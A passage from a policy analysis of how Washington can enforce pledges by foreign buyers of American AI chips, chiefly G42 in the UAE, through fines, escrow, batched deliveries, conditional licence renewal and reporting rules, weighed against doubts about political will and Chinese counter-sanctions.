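| BIS fine | $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater | Officials may struggle to collect it abroad |
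| Criminal conviction | 20 years in prison and $1 million per violation | Trials are slow, and the accused may never travel to the United States |
| Denial order | No dealings in goods covered by US export rules, for up to ten years after a conviction; temporary orders last 180 days and BIS can renew them | It also hurts American suppliers |
| Licence revocation | Loss of the permission, and of other licences after a conviction | The chips already delivered stay where they are |
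| Entity List | A licence requirement with no fixed end; BIS usually refuses such licences | Affiliates with other names can keep buying while the 50 percent rule is suspended |
| CFIUS fine | For agreements since 26 December 2024, the greatest of $5 million, the value of the transaction and the value of the violator's stake in the US business; for older ones, $250,000 or the value of the transaction | It applies only if the company has a deal before CFIUS |
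| Forced sale | The whole US business | The company must own one |

BIS's penalty limits did not rise in 2026. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, a government shutdown had left a gap in the inflation data needed to calculate the annual adjustment.

BIS has begun to use its full powers against some companies. In February 2026 Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-making equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million for illegal exports to a company on the Entity List. That was twice the value of the sales, the most the law allows. Applied Materials also accepted audits and a suspended denial order like ZTE's. But BIS settles most cases for less than the maximum, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq.

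Even so, Peters, the head of BIS enforcement, told Congress that month that the fines were too low to deter. Weapons exporters can be liable for about $1.2 million per unlawful transaction, more than three times BIS's fixed amount. A bill in Congress would raise BIS's limit to $1.2 million or four times the value of the transaction. A House committee approved it 44–0 in April 2026, according to *To amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018* on the bill tracker wtfvote.us. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (September 2026) notes that penalties are already rising while the government does less to train exporters in the rules.

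In the worked example, the bill would double the largest fine to $240 million. With thin monitoring, the expected fine would still be only $34 million, less than the $50 million gain. The value of a transaction is also open to dispute when the breach is a rental. If BIS had to use the rent instead of the price of the chips, the fine could be far smaller, so a pledge should state how to calculate the value.

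Criminal cases are too slow to protect a chip shipment. In November 2026 a jury convicted Huawei and three subsidiaries of violating sanctions on Iran, stealing trade secrets and other crimes, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese Tech Giant Huawei and Subsidiaries Convicted of Sanctions Violations* (2026). The case was already pending in 2022. By contrast, BIS banned ZTE ten weeks after asking about its bonuses.

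An escrow account like ZTE's can avoid the problem of collecting a fine abroad. The company would deposit money in an American bank before the first chips shipped and get it back, with interest, if it kept its pledge.

### Delivering chips in batches

Washington can't reliably recover a chip with any remedy in the table once it has been shipped to Abu Dhabi. Its leverage comes mostly from what the company still wants, including the next batch of chips, servicing for the chips it has, and renewal of a permission that is about to expire.

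Suppose a company has ordered 30,000 chips. By breaking its pledge, it can gain $5,000 for each chip it holds. It would earn $15,000 in profit on each chip still to be delivered. Officials have a 50% chance of discovering a breach before the next delivery. If they do, they cancel the remaining chips but impose no fines.

If the company receives all 30,000 chips at once, it can gain $150 million by breaking the pledge and has no deliveries left to lose. Delivering three batches of 10,000 deters a breach better, but only at first, because the company has less left to lose after each delivery.

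| Chips delivered so far | Gain from a breach | Expected loss if the order ends at 30,000 | Expected loss if the company hopes to buy 30,000 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $50 million | $150 million | $375 million |
| 20,000 | $100 million | $75 million | $300 million |
| 30,000 | $150 million | $0 | $225 million |

A company with a single order, delivered in batches, would keep its promise after the first batch and break it after the second, when it had more chips to misuse and fewer still to come. Smaller batches would delay the breach but not prevent it. The company stays honest throughout only if it expects to buy more later. This condition is easier to meet with AI chips, because a data-centre company must keep buying newer ones to stay competitive.

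Batches also have to be far enough apart for auditors to check each one before the next ships. If auditors need four months to inspect a site and a batch ships every three, each shipment leaves before officials know what happened to the previous one. Under the pledge, each batch should ship when the auditor approves the previous one, rather than on a fixed date.

The ability to withhold servicing adds some leverage over chips already delivered. According to Steptoe, the denial order against ZTE covered installation, maintenance, repair, modification and testing. It applied even to equipment outside US export rules if the repairer used an item subject to them. A data centre under such an order would slowly decline as machines failed and software aged. The company might find spare parts elsewhere, so losing support is a weaker threat than losing the next batch of chips.

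### G42's deadline

G42's permission to buy chips without a licence expires on 6 April 2027, but it doesn't cap the number of chips or split deliveries into batches. This gives G42 a reason to get as many chips as its suppliers can deliver before then, because the more it has, the less a refusal to renew would hurt it.

BIS still has considerable leverage because G42 could lose planned purchases much larger than those it has made so far. The 100,000 chips a year in the preliminary May 2025 framework would cost nearly $3 billion, based on Reuters' estimate of the cost of the chips approved in November 2025.

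The larger problem is that BIS expects G42 to become American by the deadline but has not tied renewal to its conduct toward China. G42 could keep every promise about Chinese ties and still lose its permission because it remained Emirati, or break one unnoticed and keep its permission because it had found American owners. Officials deter breaches by treating companies that keep their word better than those that don't, and an expiry date that applies equally to both adds nothing to that difference.

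BIS could fix this when it considers a renewal. It could release, say, 25,000 chips each quarter after an approved auditor had checked G42's customers, suppliers and owners. The permission would lapse every year unless BIS confirmed in writing that G42 had kept its published promises. An official with doubts could decline to sign, which is easier than accusing a partner of cheating.

### Will Washington punish a partner?

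Critics can fairly object that these measures won't work if the United States is unwilling to punish a friend such as the UAE. A president who relented toward a Chinese company within four weeks might never act against an Emirati one.

Given this objection, if *q* is the chance that officials impose the penalty after discovering a breach, a company keeps its promise when *p* × *q* × *L* > *G*. In the first example, with thin monitoring and all three losses at stake, *q* would have to be at least 69%. With dense monitoring, 10% would be enough. Better inspections can therefore make up for some doubt about the government's resolve, although officials who don't want to punish a company may not want to inspect it closely either.

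Officials have fined friendly companies and made them wait, but there is much less evidence that they would cut one off completely after it had built a business on American chips. T-Mobile paid the largest CFIUS fine even though its biggest shareholder is German. Applied Materials, an important American supplier, paid the maximum penalty. In October 2025 Washington approved chips for American companies in the UAE while G42 waited.

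A milder penalty may deter more than a harsher one if officials are more willing to use it. For example, they could stop deliveries for three months. If the 20,000 chips in the first example each earned $15,000 over five years, a three-month delay would cost the company about $15 million, which is too little on its own. Adding $100 million from an escrow account would bring the loss to $115 million. That would deter a breach only if monitoring were dense.

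The pledge can also make the penalty automatic. Deliveries would stop when the auditor reported a serious breach and resume when officials certified that the company had fixed it. The president could still order deliveries to resume, as Trump did for ZTE, but someone would have to sign a public document giving the reason.

### Emirati money and the Trump family's company

The Senate Banking Democrats argue that money has made punishment even less likely. Their 2026 document, which relies on press reports, alleges that an entity linked to Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025. Trump family entities reportedly received at least $187 million up front, and the family of Steve Witkoff, a co-founder whom Trump had chosen as his Middle East envoy, at least $31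 million.

G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, and its general counsel, Martin Edelman, then joined World Liberty's board, according to the document. Another G42 executive became World Liberty's chief strategic adviser and kept his job at G42.

The Democrats list ten later policy decisions that benefited the UAE, including CFIUS's clearance of G42's investment in Cerebras, the end of the AI Diffusion Rule and the approval of G42's 35,000 chips. They say these decisions "raise the possibility" of a pay-to-play scheme. Their document does not include responses from the people they accuse. The White House has answered similar charges by saying Trump's children manage his assets through a trust and he has no conflict of interest.

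The sequence of events does not prove that the payments caused the decisions. The administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule for every country, and it approved the same number of chips for Humain as for G42 on the same day. G42 also had to wait while American companies got their licences, which would be surprising if the investment had simply bought access. But several officials and companies on both sides of the chip negotiations had a financial connection that would be absent in an ordinary export case, and Congress could reasonably ask for the records.

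Deterrence can suffer even if nobody made a corrupt bargain, because it depends on whether G42's managers believe that officials would act against a company whose chair has invested in the president's family business. If they doubt it, *q* is low whatever the officials intend. Congress could raise *q* by requiring BIS to report any suspected breach to the committee leaders of both parties within a fixed time, and to explain in writing any decision to take no action.

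### Pressure from Beijing

A company can also face punishment for keeping its pledge. China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 forbids organisations and individuals from carrying out or assisting discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese citizens and companies, and those who suffer a loss can sue in a Chinese court. Under rules from the same year, the commerce ministry can order Chinese companies and individuals not to comply with foreign laws that it considers an unjustified attempt to regulate their business abroad.

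The ministry also keeps an "unreliable entity list" of foreign companies that it can bar from trading with or investing in China. A company can be listed for cutting off normal business with a Chinese partner. In February 2025 the ministry listed PVH, the American owner of Calvin Klein, after investigating whether it had boycotted cotton from Xinjiang. A data-centre company that turned away Chinese customers at Washington's request could face a similar accusation.

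The politics are becoming harder. In July 2026, when members of Congress moved to add three China-focused export-control measures to the annual defence act, Beijing denounced American chip curbs as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

The threat of Chinese retaliation raises the gain from breaking a pledge, because a company that breaks it avoids the retaliation. Suppose the company in the first example expected to lose $30 million in China if it refused the Chinese developer. Its gain from accepting would rise from $50 million to $80 million. With thin monitoring, the expected American penalty of $73 million would no longer be enough to deter it, even with the next delivery at stake.

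How much Beijing can threaten a company depends on what the company has in China. G42 says it has sold its Chinese investments. If so, a Chinese court would find little to seize. A South-East Asian company with Chinese lenders, customers and suppliers has far more to lose. The most exposed companies are those halfway through a sale, because they have announced the break but still own Chinese assets that regulators can freeze. That is a good reason for a pledge to set an early deadline for the sale and let the company finish selling before it announces the break.

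ZTE's settlement shows one way to handle conflicting orders. ZTE may withhold documents that are Chinese state secrets, but it must tell BIS how many there are, describe each one and confirm that it has asked Beijing to release them. A chip pledge could similarly give the company a few days to report any Chinese order or lawsuit that conflicts with its promises. Washington could then pause deliveries while the two sides looked for a solution, and treat the company as in breach only if it had secretly obeyed Beijing.
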